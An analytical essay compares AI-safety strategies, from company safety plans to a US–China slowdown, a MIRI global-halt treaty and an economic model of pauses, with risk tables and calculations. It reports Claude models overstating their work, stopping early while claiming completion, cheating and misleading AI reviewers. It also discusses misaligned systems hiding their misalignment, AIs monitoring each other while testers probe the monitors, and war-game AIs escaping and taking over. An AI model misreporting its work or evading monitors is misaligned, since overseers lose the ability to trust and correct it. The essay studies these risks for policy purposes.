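Readers of Shlegeris's post doubted that ten concerned employees could achieve much at a company that did not share their concern. Shlegeris had assumed the team might get about 3% of the company's computing power. One sceptic estimated 0.3%. Ten people are 1% of 1,000 researchers, and the sceptic lowered that figure because safety teams need less computing power and the company would value their work less. A defender of the 3% figure replied that some of the team's projects, such as monitoring how staff use AI internally or training a model to give good advice, would appeal to the company for other reasons.

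The sceptic thought even 0.3% was enough for useful research. The sceptic's more serious objection was that almost every useful safeguard disrupts someone else's work. In a large company, even getting the necessary information means interrupting busy people. The sceptic made a partial exception for monitoring that runs after the fact and delays nobody. Both sides agreed that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would struggle, and that at least some of the ten would need political skills that are unusual in the field.

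If the sceptic is right, Plan D's risk is closer to Plan E's than the table suggests. Raising it from 45% to 60% would add about five points to the overall risk. It would also make moving out of Plan D more valuable and work within it less valuable, which would weaken half of Greenblatt's recommendation but not the case for Plan C.

### Are a few months enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, raises a different objection to Plan C. In an interview recorded in July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that a few months, or even a year, probably isn't enough time to solve alignment. A capable misaligned system may hide its misalignment until hiding no longer matters, so developers can't rely on finding and fixing each fault. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart training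 with a different design, and the delays add up. Some safety measures also take time, for example by making a training run longer.

Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers would manage it even in a decade. He is more hopeful if people spend the decade first building trustworthy AI researchers of roughly human ability, then running a vast number of them at high speed. Both he and Greenblatt therefore rely on AI labour, but they differ over how long people need before they can trust it. If the risk under Plan C were 40% instead of 25%, the overall risk in the table would rise from 34.6% to about 40%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C would then lower the overall risk by only half a point instead of two, and most of the benefit of political will would come from reaching Plan B or A.

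Some of the evidence for Kokotajlo's side comes from Greenblatt himself. In April 2026 he published Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that on long or difficult tasks the models often oversold their work, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and sometimes cheated without making that clear. Having a second AI review the work helped, but a misleading write-up could fool it, occasionally even when he had told it to look for that exact kind of cheating. He suspected that training had rewarded the models for looking successful on tasks that are hard to grade, and he did not think they were pursuing a hidden plan.

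Alignment research contains many tasks of this kind. Experts disagree about what counts as progress, and no program can check the answer. Greenblatt concluded that the problem hurts safety work more than capabilities work and makes a quick handoff more dangerous. Plans C and D both depend on a handoff and leave the least time to discover that convincing research is wrong. His evidence is mainly one person's experience with unusually demanding tasks. He gave a 70% chance that the specific behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar problems would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check.

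Soon after the five plans appeared, one commentator objected that Greenblatt assumes safety work uses up a company's lead. The commentator suspected that it currently adds to the lead, because better-aligned models are also better products, and that companies invest less in alignment than their own interests justify. If so, a company that didn't care about takeover risk would still do much of the work, and political will would matter less than the plans imply. Greenblatt grants part of this in his April post. He expects the easily noticed faults to improve fairly quickly by default, since customers dislike them, but he is sceptical that commercial pressure alone will fix the ones that customers can't see.

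### What the takeover figures leave out

All the risk estimates are Greenblatt's own judgement. He has a better forecasting record than most, having come second among 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI developments in 2025. But forecasting developments that can be checked within about a year is a different skill from estimating the risk of takeover after a ten-year international slowdown, for which nobody has a track record. He also works in technical safety, and his conclusion supports the importance of that field, though his high estimate of the risk under Plan D does not flatter it.

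The risk estimates for the plans cover only misaligned takeover. When Shlegeris asked on the podcast for his "P(doom)", Greenblatt replied that it depends on which outcomes count. His 35% covers misaligned takeover. He gave about 50% for anything that goes catastrophically wrong during AI development and destroys much of the future's value. That includes a seizure of power by people who then do terrible things with it, but not takeovers by AIs that turn out to behave reasonably.

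The extra fifteen points of risk may not apply equally to every plan. Plan B gives one government a lead of up to three years in a technology that could overpower all its rivals. Suppose that human power grabs and similar disasters add 25 points to the risk under B and 10 under D, where no one actor is so far ahead. The totals are then 40% and 55%, and moving ten points of probability from D to B lowers the total risk by 1.5 points instead of three. These numbers are invented, but Carlsmith's worry about restraint that concentrates power is also a reason to expect more of this risk under B.

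Shlegeris said on the podcast that takeover is not by far the largest source of his uncertainty about the future. He gave similar weight to people concentrating power and to people making poor choices about what to do with it. Greenblatt guessed that a future in which people stay in control, with most of its resources held by countries about as democratic as France, would achieve only 10% to 20% of the value he considers possible. To show how much this matters, he compared a 5% takeover risk and a future otherwise worth 10% of the maximum with an 80% takeover risk and a future otherwise worth 50%. If a takeover counts as zero, the second option has a slightly higher expected value, 10% against 9.5%. Greenblatt said it would be a terrible trade to make.

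## AI 2040: the odds of a US–China deal and the odds of surviving under one

Greenblatt put the takeover risk at 7% in a world with strong international cooperation. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), he and five co-authors describe, year by year, how such a world might come about. In their scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* presents this scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. The authors have also estimated how likely Plan A is to happen and how well it would turn out.

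### The plan step by step

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue of the 2028 US election, and in 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown to China, which accepts. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China's leaders share some American worries and are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

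Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement relies on tracking chips. Only a few factories make AI chips, and most of the chips sit in data centres that are too large to hide. Companies declare the chips they own, and each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. All new training stops for about six months while engineers install monitoring devices. After that, companies may train AI only in monitored data centres, and they must publish their training methods. Data centres that serve customers keep their users' conversations private.

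In the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared limit on AI capability together and at the same rate. Each regulates its own companies but can see what the other permits from the published research, which also lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Around 2035, AI matches top human experts in every field, and regulators halt any further rise in capability. Companies can still make more copies of these systems, so the economy keeps growing very fast. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) puts the scenario's growth at about 50% in 2032.

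Researchers work on alignment during the stop. They assume the AIs may be misaligned, so AIs from rival companies monitor each other's work while testers look for ways past the monitors. Researchers then adjust the training and inspect the results until the AIs seem honest in every situation tested. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo calls such systems "non-robustly virtuous", because an untested situation could still change their behaviour. A vast workforce of these AIs then looks for alignment methods that would still work for superintelligence, ideally with mathematical proof. In the scenario, they succeed, and regulators start to lift the limit in 2040. If they had failed, the governments could have extended the stop.

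### Two probabilities and their product

Kokotajlo recalled in the interview that the authors' estimates for Plan A, "or something like it", range from about 5% to 20%. He put the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at "something like 15%", adding that different people have different answers. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and one bullet in six chambers does give about 17%. Multiplying the chance of a deal by the chance of avoiding catastrophe under it gives:

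```
P(deal and no catastrophe) = P(deal) × P(no catastrophe | deal)

Low end:   0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%
High end:  0.20 × 0.85 = 17%
```

The result, about 4–17%, leaves out the chance that things go well without a deal. Suppose a world without a deal has a 40% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which roughly fits Kokotajlo's view that, under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on people. Worlds without a deal then add 38 percentage points at the low end (0.95 × 0.40) and 32 at the high end (0.80 × 0.40), for a total of 42–49%. Most of that total comes from worlds without a deal because they are much more likely.

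Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, also estimated the chances of avoiding a misaligned takeover and of reaching a great future under each of the main US options. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures. Five of the authors also estimated how likely each option is. Their range for Plan A is 3–15%, a little lower than the one Kokotajlo recalled. The weights below are illustrative values within the authors' ranges.

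| US option | Authors' odds that it happens | Weight (illustrative) | No misaligned takeover | Great future | Contribution to "no takeover" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 9% | 72% | 42% | 6.5 points |
| B: sabotage of China's AI programme | 8–15% | 12% | 50% | 25% | 6.0 points |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 16% | 45% | 25% | 7.2 points |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 10–20% | 15% | 40% | 20% | 6.0 points |
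| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 38% | 25% | 10% | 9.5 points |
| Other, including an indefinite halt | | 10% | not scored | not scored | 0 to 10 points |
| **Overall** | | **100%** | | | **35 to 45 points** |

Of the options Lifland scored, Plan A has the best odds of avoiding a takeover, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the overall chance of avoiding one. The race accounts for more because it is about four times as likely to happen. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the race to Plan A would still raise the overall chance by 4.7 points.

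Three of the plan's authors have estimated the risk that remains under a strong international deal. Greenblatt put it at 7%, Kokotajlo at 15% and Lifland at 28%. They answered slightly different questions. Greenblatt assumed about ten extra years and heavy investment in safety, while Lifland took a median across better and worse versions of the plan. Kokotajlo did not define "total catastrophe", which may cover more than takeover. Even so, the estimates differ fourfold among people who worked on the same document, which is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

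### How each route depends on the other

The deal helps alignment mainly by giving researchers more time. Lifland estimates that going from AI that can automate coding to AI capable of a takeover takes about six years under Plan A and about one year in a race. The extra time probably does not explain the whole gap between 72% and 25%, since the deal also opens research to outside scrutiny and makes it easier for companies to use safer but less efficient methods.

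The deal in turn depends on alignment research succeeding, because AI 2040 doesn't expect the deal to last. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons, one of which is that treaties lapse. The START treaties on US and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades but expired in 2026 after tensions over Ukraine, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

Inspectors would also miss some chips. Alexander estimates that 1.5% of existing chips would be hidden, while in the scenario each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with that much computing power would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build ever better successors.

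Chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous system, anyone could be hiding one, and inspections can no longer give much assurance that nobody is. Uneven growth could also cause trouble. If the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of US to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in ten years, so the plan includes agreed limits on growth.

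An agreement with a 5% chance of collapse each year has a 57% chance of lasting the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. At 10% a year, the chance falls to 31%. The true rate might decline over time. Kokotajlo argues that both countries would lose more by leaving each year, because a collapse would destroy all the computing power built since 2029 and set both economies back. An economic model discussed later also addresses how long such a pause can last.

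Collapse rates this high are hard to reconcile with a 15% chance of catastrophe. Kokotajlo expects a collapse to restart the race. If a restarted race ended in catastrophe half the time, the chance of a collapse could be at most 30%, or about 3% a year, even if nothing else went wrong. But he thinks another failure is more likely, that regulators approve dangerous systems they believe are safe. So the 15% makes sense only if the agreement is unusually durable, a restarted race is much safer than today's, or "doing Plan A" excludes agreements that fall apart early. Lifland's 28% is compatible with a higher chance of collapse.

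### A deal that collapses after four years

Suppose the two governments sign a deal in 2029 and it collapses in 2033. It would count as a success if checked in 2032, but as a failure if it had to last until 2040. To judge the value of those four years, one has to compare the world after the collapse with a world that never had a deal.

The world could be more dangerous after a deal collapses. Kokotajlo gives the example of a world that is one year away from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033 it has so much more computing power that the same race might take a month. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this problem "dry tinder".

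AI 2040's remedy is to ensure that the new chips don't outlast the deal. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. Alternatively, or in addition, each new chip would stop working unless it kept receiving a code from the rival country. With those chips gone, the race would restart from roughly its 2029 position, but with four more years of alignment science and a better-prepared public. Kokotajlo thinks this would be no worse than never having had a deal, and perhaps somewhat better.

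Whether a failed deal helps or does harm depends on how often the remedy works. Take Lifland's 25% as the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race with no earlier deal, and suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance after a collapse is 35% if the new chips are gone and 15% if they survive. If the remedy works 70% of the time, the overall chance after a collapse is 0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 15%, or 29%. The failed deal then adds four percentage points, compared with 47 for a shift from the race to Plan A on Lifland's figures. If the remedy works half the time, the failed deal makes no difference, and if it works less often, the deal does harm.

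The deal's value also depends on what people do with the four years. Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred war games in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. In one game, the governments restricted computing power without finding out what anyone used it for. They cut it so far that few people could work with the AIs, and alignment research made little progress. A few years later a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice.

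The ten or so games that started with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A went much better on average than the others. This is weak evidence for the plan because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned, and because assuming that both countries are interested skips the hardest political step.

### A deal that concentrates power

In one war game, researchers aligned the AIs, but the US president used the power struggle over them to become a dictator and then divided the world with Xi Jinping. By Plan A's standards this would not be a good outcome, because the plan aims to prevent concentrated power, war between great powers, mass loss of income and misuse by terrorists, as well as loss of control. Anyone who defines success only as avoiding an AI takeover would have to count it as a good outcome. Plan A requires companies to publish their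 research, partly so that nobody can secretly train AIs to serve a president or a chief executive.

Kokotajlo expects power to be less concentrated under the plan than under options B to D, but he does not claim it would be less concentrated than it is today. Some critics think the plan would create a powerful global regulator. He replies that each country would regulate its own industry, and that the greater danger is an intelligence explosion that puts one company or government far ahead of everyone else.

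Lifland's two columns give a rough way to value such outcomes. Under Plan A there is a 72% chance of no misaligned takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future. If every great future is also one without a misaligned takeover, the remaining 30 points cover futures that avoid takeover and still disappoint, some of them because a few people hold all the power. Count a great future as 1, a takeover as 0 and these disappointing futures as v:

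```
Plan A:  0.42 + 0.30v
Race:    0.10 + 0.15v
```

If v is 0.5, Plan A is worth 0.57 and the race 0.175. If v is 0, they are worth 0.42 and 0.10. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is worse than a takeover might set v at −1, which gives 0.12 and −0.05. Plan A also stays ahead of B, C+ and C at all three values. On these estimates, a person's view of concentrated power changes how much a deal is worth but not whether it beats the alternatives Lifland scored.

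### Algorithms that need little computing power

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement on the forum LessWrong argued that limits on large data centres would not be enough, because researchers might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. The reader wanted legal penalties for spreading new methods, and ideally an end to AI research. The objection is awkward for Plan A because the plan requires companies to publish their methods, and a secret project can use whatever they publish.

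AI 2040 does try to slow algorithmic progress. Its plan steers companies towards larger training runs, since governments can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw an algorithm. One author replied to the reader that a ban on sharing ideas would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to a stricter plan if there were enough political will. Another participant objected to the reader's proposal because, if American and Chinese officials shared an efficient algorithm in secret, either government could run it without the other noticing.

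The disagreement is about how much progress is possible without large computers. One commenter who supported the plan estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If the true share is much lower, a secret project would need less than a decade, and alignment researchers would also have less time.

Others would reverse the plan and let algorithms improve while restricting the supply of chips. One participant thought this could give the world 15 to 30 more years in many scenarios. Kokotajlo has said he would be very happy with a plan of this kind, since there would be no stock of new chips to speed up a later race. He still prefers to build the chips because safe AI may require them. If the safest design takes ten times as much computing power, a world that has kept building chips could have enough to run it within a year or two.

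### Whether governments would agree

A reader of the announcement on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the plan assumes American leaders will see AI policy as inseparable from competition with China by 2028, when most politicians treat the two as unrelated. The reader also argued that a government that really believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands.

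Kokotajlo agrees that the plan is unlikely, as is each of its main parts, including a major deal with China, a serious slowdown by the companies and full publication of research. China's leaders probably believe that waiting helps them, and he doesn't expect them to want a deal as long as they believe that. Even if both sides wanted one, chip smuggling could prevent it, because China can't prove that it is complying if it doesn't know where its own chips are.

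He thinks a deal is worth trying for because political limits can change quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, became allies after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. In the war games, leaders who had let the AI race continue several times agreed to shut down AI after a system escaped, though usually too late. He now also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, since China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already made sacrifices. He discussed on a Lawfare podcast why he had already changed his estimate of the plan's chances, so the 5–20% range may no longer match his view.

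### Plan S

The scenario also includes Plan S ("shut it all down"), which would halt development of more capable AI indefinitely while leaving existing systems in use. The LessWrong participant who suggested restricting the supply of chips favoured a halt of more than 25 years as an alternative. Another commenter wanted to use the time under Plan S to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do next. An author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence within 30 years was almost impossible.

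Another reason to prefer a halt is distrust of the officials who would raise the limit. Kokotajlo says that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, expect decision-makers to approve systems that only seem aligned, well before the trustworthy AI researchers in his plan exist. Under a halt, officials would not have to judge whether new systems are aligned.

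Plan A warns that if a new president abandons a halt after several years without progress on alignment, the world will face the original problem, having gained little from the wait. A secret project could also overtake the halted public projects, whereas under Plan A governments can let the public projects advance just fast enough to stay ahead. Kokotajlo nevertheless considers Plan S much more reasonable than a race, and says he might switch to something like it if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades.

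Lifland did not score Plan S, so his figures don't show whether it is the better plan. If both agreements had the same 5% yearly chance of collapse, a 25-year halt would have a 28% chance of lasting, about half that of a deal that has to last eleven years, until 2040. A supporter of Plan S therefore has to believe that a simple ban would be much less likely to collapse than a complicated agreement, or that eleven years is too little time to solve alignment.

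## The proposal for a global halt: success defined as not building superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have explained why they prefer a halt like Plan S and how governments could enforce one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a halt with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They assess each for four dangers: loss of control to AI, misuse by people such as terrorists, war between great powers, and lock-in, in which a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent. They conclude that all but the halt carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In its *Summary* (2026) of the report, MIRI still holds that a global halt is the only sufficient response, and that governments that aren't ready for one should start by building the means to stop.

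### Four scenarios and their conditions

In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build an off switch, meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring they would need to stop dangerous AI anywhere. An emergency or a change of mind then leads to a pause of months or years, followed by a moratorium that could last decades. The halt has to be global, cover the use of dangerous systems as well as their training, and survive changes of government better than the nuclear agreement with Iran did. Barnett and Scher think the hardest step is winning over the main decision-makers.

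In the "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. The project succeeds only if the government stays ahead of China, keeps dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, avoids a war, finds enough chips and good enough methods, aligns the superintelligence, uses it to gain a decisive advantage, and prevents a power grab at home.

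The "Light-Touch" scenario resembles the present, with companies making most of the decisions. It could end with American companies gaining a decisive military lead, with defensive technology that blocks every serious attack, or with an agreement to develop AI slowly under mutual monitoring. Barnett and Scher argue that these outcomes require alignment to be fairly easy and defences to keep up with new weapons, including biological ones.

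Under "Threat of Sabotage", rivals hold back because each expects the other to wreck any project that goes too far. Both sides need to know where the limit lies and be able to detect a violation and act on it before the violator gains a decisive lead. Security at AI projects has to be strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to sabotage them. Even if all this works, a country might build a misaligned system for economic reasons.

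| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings come mainly from how the scenarios are described, and the descriptions favour the halt. The halt is described as enforced worldwide and lifted only once governments have good reason to think AI is safe, so a low risk of losing control almost follows from the wording. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but the difficulty doesn't affect the ratings. The national project's rating, by contrast, covers an attempt and all the ways it could go wrong. A like-for-like comparison would also rate an attempted halt, including cases where it breaks down.

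### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) turns the preferred scenario into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers.

The treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations in training). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not repeat the training of many of them. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, took about four and five times the limit to train.

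The proposal requires anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police look for undeclared chips, and inspectors initially have continuous physical access to the declared ones. Countries outside the treaty can't buy AI chips or the equipment for making them. If one of them works towards superintelligence anyway, members can impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means.

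The treaty also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but think the limits on training would fail without it. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 within the 10²⁴ limit after about 15 months, and with too little computation to be monitored after about five and a half years. The same would become possible for more dangerous systems. Verification would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is more feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

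A weaker halt would provide less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. They acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree, so they propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full treaty.

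### What counts as success

If success means that nobody builds superintelligence before a given date, a halt succeeds by lasting until then. The alignment route can hardly succeed by this test, because even a perfectly safe superintelligence in 2035 would count as a failure. A national project that hit a hardware limit would pass, although Barnett and Scher list that outcome among the project's failures. If success instead means the safe arrival of superintelligence, the definition favors the alignment route, and a permanent halt never succeeds.

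Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments adopt a halt that has a 60% chance of lasting until 2050. If it collapses, someone builds superintelligence before 2050. Without a halt, the chance that someone builds it by then is 90%. In either case, superintelligence has a 50% chance of being safe and otherwise takes over.

| Success means | With a halt | Without a halt |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence by 2050 | 60% | 10% |
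| Safe superintelligence by 2050 | 20% | 45% |
| No takeover by 2050 | 80% | 55% |

The halt does better than alignment under the first and third definitions of success and worse under the second, although every row uses the same forecasts. The third definition is the fairest because it counts both a lasting halt and working alignment as success. But it only measures outcomes up to 2050, when the 60% of worlds with a lasting halt have yet to face the alignment problem.

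Removing the deadline shows what the halt has to achieve. Let s be the chance that superintelligence eventually arrives safely in a world that doesn't have it by 2050. The chance of a safe arrival at any date is then:

```
With a halt:     0.20 + 0.60s
Without a halt:  0.45 + 0.10s
```

The halt is the better option only if s is above 50%, the chance that superintelligence arrives safely without the extra time. So by this definition, the delay has to improve the odds of alignment, and governments have to lift the halt at some point.

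The table also assumes that governments have already adopted the halt. A campaign that makes adoption five percentage points more likely raises the chance of no takeover by 2050 by 0.05 × (80% − 55%), or 1.25 percentage points.

None of the three definitions accounts for what people lose by waiting. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), who considers only the interests of people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, each year of delay means some of them die before they can benefit. Bostrom finds that a slowdown of more than a few years is generally not worth it for them. Carlsmith also gives weight to future generations, for whom a longer delay is easier to justify.

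### How the halt is supposed to end

The MIRI researchers do not want to prevent superintelligence forever. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks, and the treaty's title refers only to "premature" creation. By their own account, then, the halt is an intermediate stage whose success depends on what comes after it.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers would need years of success on the field's problems and broad agreement that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious development project under global monitoring. They might also want answers to mass unemployment and concentrated power first.

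This makes the coordination route depend on the alignment route. Barnett and Scher expect the technical work to take years or decades, and say the field doesn't yet have even a theoretical roadmap. To have an even chance of lasting thirty years, a halt could have at most a 2.3% chance of collapsing each year. They fault Light-Touch and Threat of Sabotage because neither clearly leads to a world with low lasting risk, yet they leave most questions about how the halt itself would end to the future. They argue that people would then have more time and political support to answer them.

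AI systems could shorten the wait by doing the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to be either already aligned or controlled well enough to do useful work even when it conflicts with their goals, and Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely.

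### Why counting conditions is not enough

A plan with many conditions looks less likely to work than a plan with few. Michael Dickens makes this case in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, an essay that Dickens drafted in 2025 and finished about a year later. It takes Google's safety plan of April 2025, which Dickens considers the best from any leading AI company, and lists eight conditions that must all hold:

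1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Google or someone else can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests can bring out any dangerous capabilities a model has.
5. The AI systems that help with alignment research are aligned, or people can easily spot misalignment, or the research works without aligned systems.
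6. Google spends enough of its computing power on this research instead of on something more profitable.
7. An AI that is useful enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten humanity's existence.
8. AI that falls short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

If each condition has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the plan has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of meeting all eight. A rival plan with only three conditions, each at 50%, has a 12.5% chance. The plan with more conditions is therefore more than three times as likely to work. The two plans would be equally likely to work only if each of the eight conditions had about a 77% chance.

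If the conditions aren't independent, their individual probabilities don't determine the probability that all of them hold. For eight conditions at 90% each, that probability can range from 20%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. For three conditions at 50% each, it can range from zero to 50%.

The number of steps in a plan also depends on how finely someone describes it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that Google notices danger in time. If the forecaster then splits this into three steps and gives each 90% out of habit, the total falls to 73%, although the plan hasn't changed. To keep the total at 90%, the forecaster would need to give each step about a 96.5% chance, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

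Dickens reads Barnett and Scher's report as showing that the halt depends on the fewest conditions. But listed in as much detail as Google's plan, the halt also has at least eight. The United States and China must both want it. Other countries must join or give in to pressure. Inspectors must find most of the existing chips, and the research ban must hold. Nobody can discover a cheap alternative to today's methods. The treaty must survive changes of government, alignment research must succeed before it lapses, and leaders must recognise that success. The last two conditions drop out if success means only that nobody builds superintelligence.

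Dickens concedes in a footnote that the joint probability of all the conditions matters, not their number, but maintains that fewer conditions generally mean better odds. That rule is reasonable when two plans are described in equal detail and their conditions are about equally demanding. The essay's main recommendation, which doesn't depend on this rule, is to make "breadth-first" plans, in which one measure still works if the conditions for another fail. If three independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being met, a plan has a 12.5% chance of meeting its requirements when it needs all three, but an 87.5% chance when any one is enough. The fifth condition in Google's plan already has this form, since any of three possibilities would satisfy it.

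### Whether to keep working on alignment

A broad strategy in this sense would pursue a halt and alignment research together, but some supporters of a halt would drop the research. Carlsmith attributes a view close to this to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should instead stop AI, enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. The draft treaty does not drop alignment research, since the halt it describes can't end without it.

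Carlsmith thinks a halt deserves serious effort, but that focusing only on a ban makes sense if one is highly confident that humanity can't survive without one lasting several decades. He sees no basis for that confidence. He thinks better alignment methods make the difference in some realistic futures, with and without a halt, even if alignment is hard. He puts most hope in making AI systems safe enough to do alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow. He expects enhancing people to take more than a decade, because scientists would first have to develop the methods and the enhanced people would then have to do the research at human speed.

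Carlsmith also doubts that a halt could last that long. At past rates of algorithmic progress, a rogue project with a tenth of the computing power of a leader that had paused would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a halt, but secret research on algorithms would be much harder for governments to detect than data centres. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding dangerous AI back for a few years and possibly longer, and that the first years are the most valuable for alignment research. Scher and colleagues don't claim to know how hard alignment is, but they want governments to be ready for a halt of decades in case alignment takes that long. If it does, and Carlsmith is right about how long a halt can last, the halt would probably end before the work was done.

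Approving new systems would be difficult even if the halt lasted. An American company seeking approval would have to show an international body why its system was safe, which could mean revealing its most valuable methods. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that China would learn these methods at once and that any secret Chinese project would use them. A halt that approves nothing avoids this problem, but governments would have to solve it before they could lift the halt together.

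## A model that puts a pause and safety research in the same equations

A pause would outlast the alignment problem only if the agreement held for longer than the research took. People usually estimate these two durations separately. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan puts both in one model, in which growing computing power speeds up AI and also makes a pause harder to keep.

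### From computing power to danger

The model starts when AI can do all the coding in AI research and ends when it outperforms top human experts in every field. Gan calls this span the takeoff period. A developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Without restraint, half goes to capability research and 5% to safety. Computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research that produces their successors. As a result, the second half of the capability range takes only about three of the period's 18 months.

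Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against every later model. The danger at any moment comes partly from having a model of a given ability in use, and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge lowers both in the same proportion. With time t in months:

```
Computing power:   K(t)   = K(0) × 2^(t/6)
Capability:        dF/dt  = φ(F) × √(x × K)
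Safety knowledge:  dS/dt  = 0.0861 × y(s)
Monthly danger:    λ      = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)
```

F runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. x is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, and s is the share that goes to safety research. φ(F) is the productivity of capability research, which rises tenfold over the takeoff. The function h gives the danger of using a model, and k gives the danger of advancing to a stronger one. The multiplier y(s) is 1 when safety research gets its usual 5% of computing power, and it rises more slowly than s.

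The danger is proportional to e^(−S), so every 0.69 added to S halves it. A year of safety research at the usual share adds 12 × 0.0861, or about 1.03, which cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been (e^(−1.03)).

Gan calculates the probability of catastrophe by adding up the monthly danger over the whole takeoff. A total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). The baseline is an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe, or a total of 1.386. An extra year of safety research at the start cuts that total to about 0.49, and the danger during that year adds about 0.02. The new total of 0.51 gives a 40% chance of catastrophe.

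The 40% is an input to the model, taken from the AI Futures Project's suggestion that outside risk assessors and a government cap on risk might lower the danger from 75% to 40%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes this drop comes from a 12-month pause during which computing power stands still, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. Nobody has measured that productivity. If it were half the calculated value, a year of research would cut later danger only to about 60%.

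### What a pause does to the risk

The model has two countries. The follower is six months behind the leader and accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. At first, 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. The spread of ideas falls toward zero as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

| Chance of catastrophe from either country | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
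|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone, at its best start | 29% | 49% |
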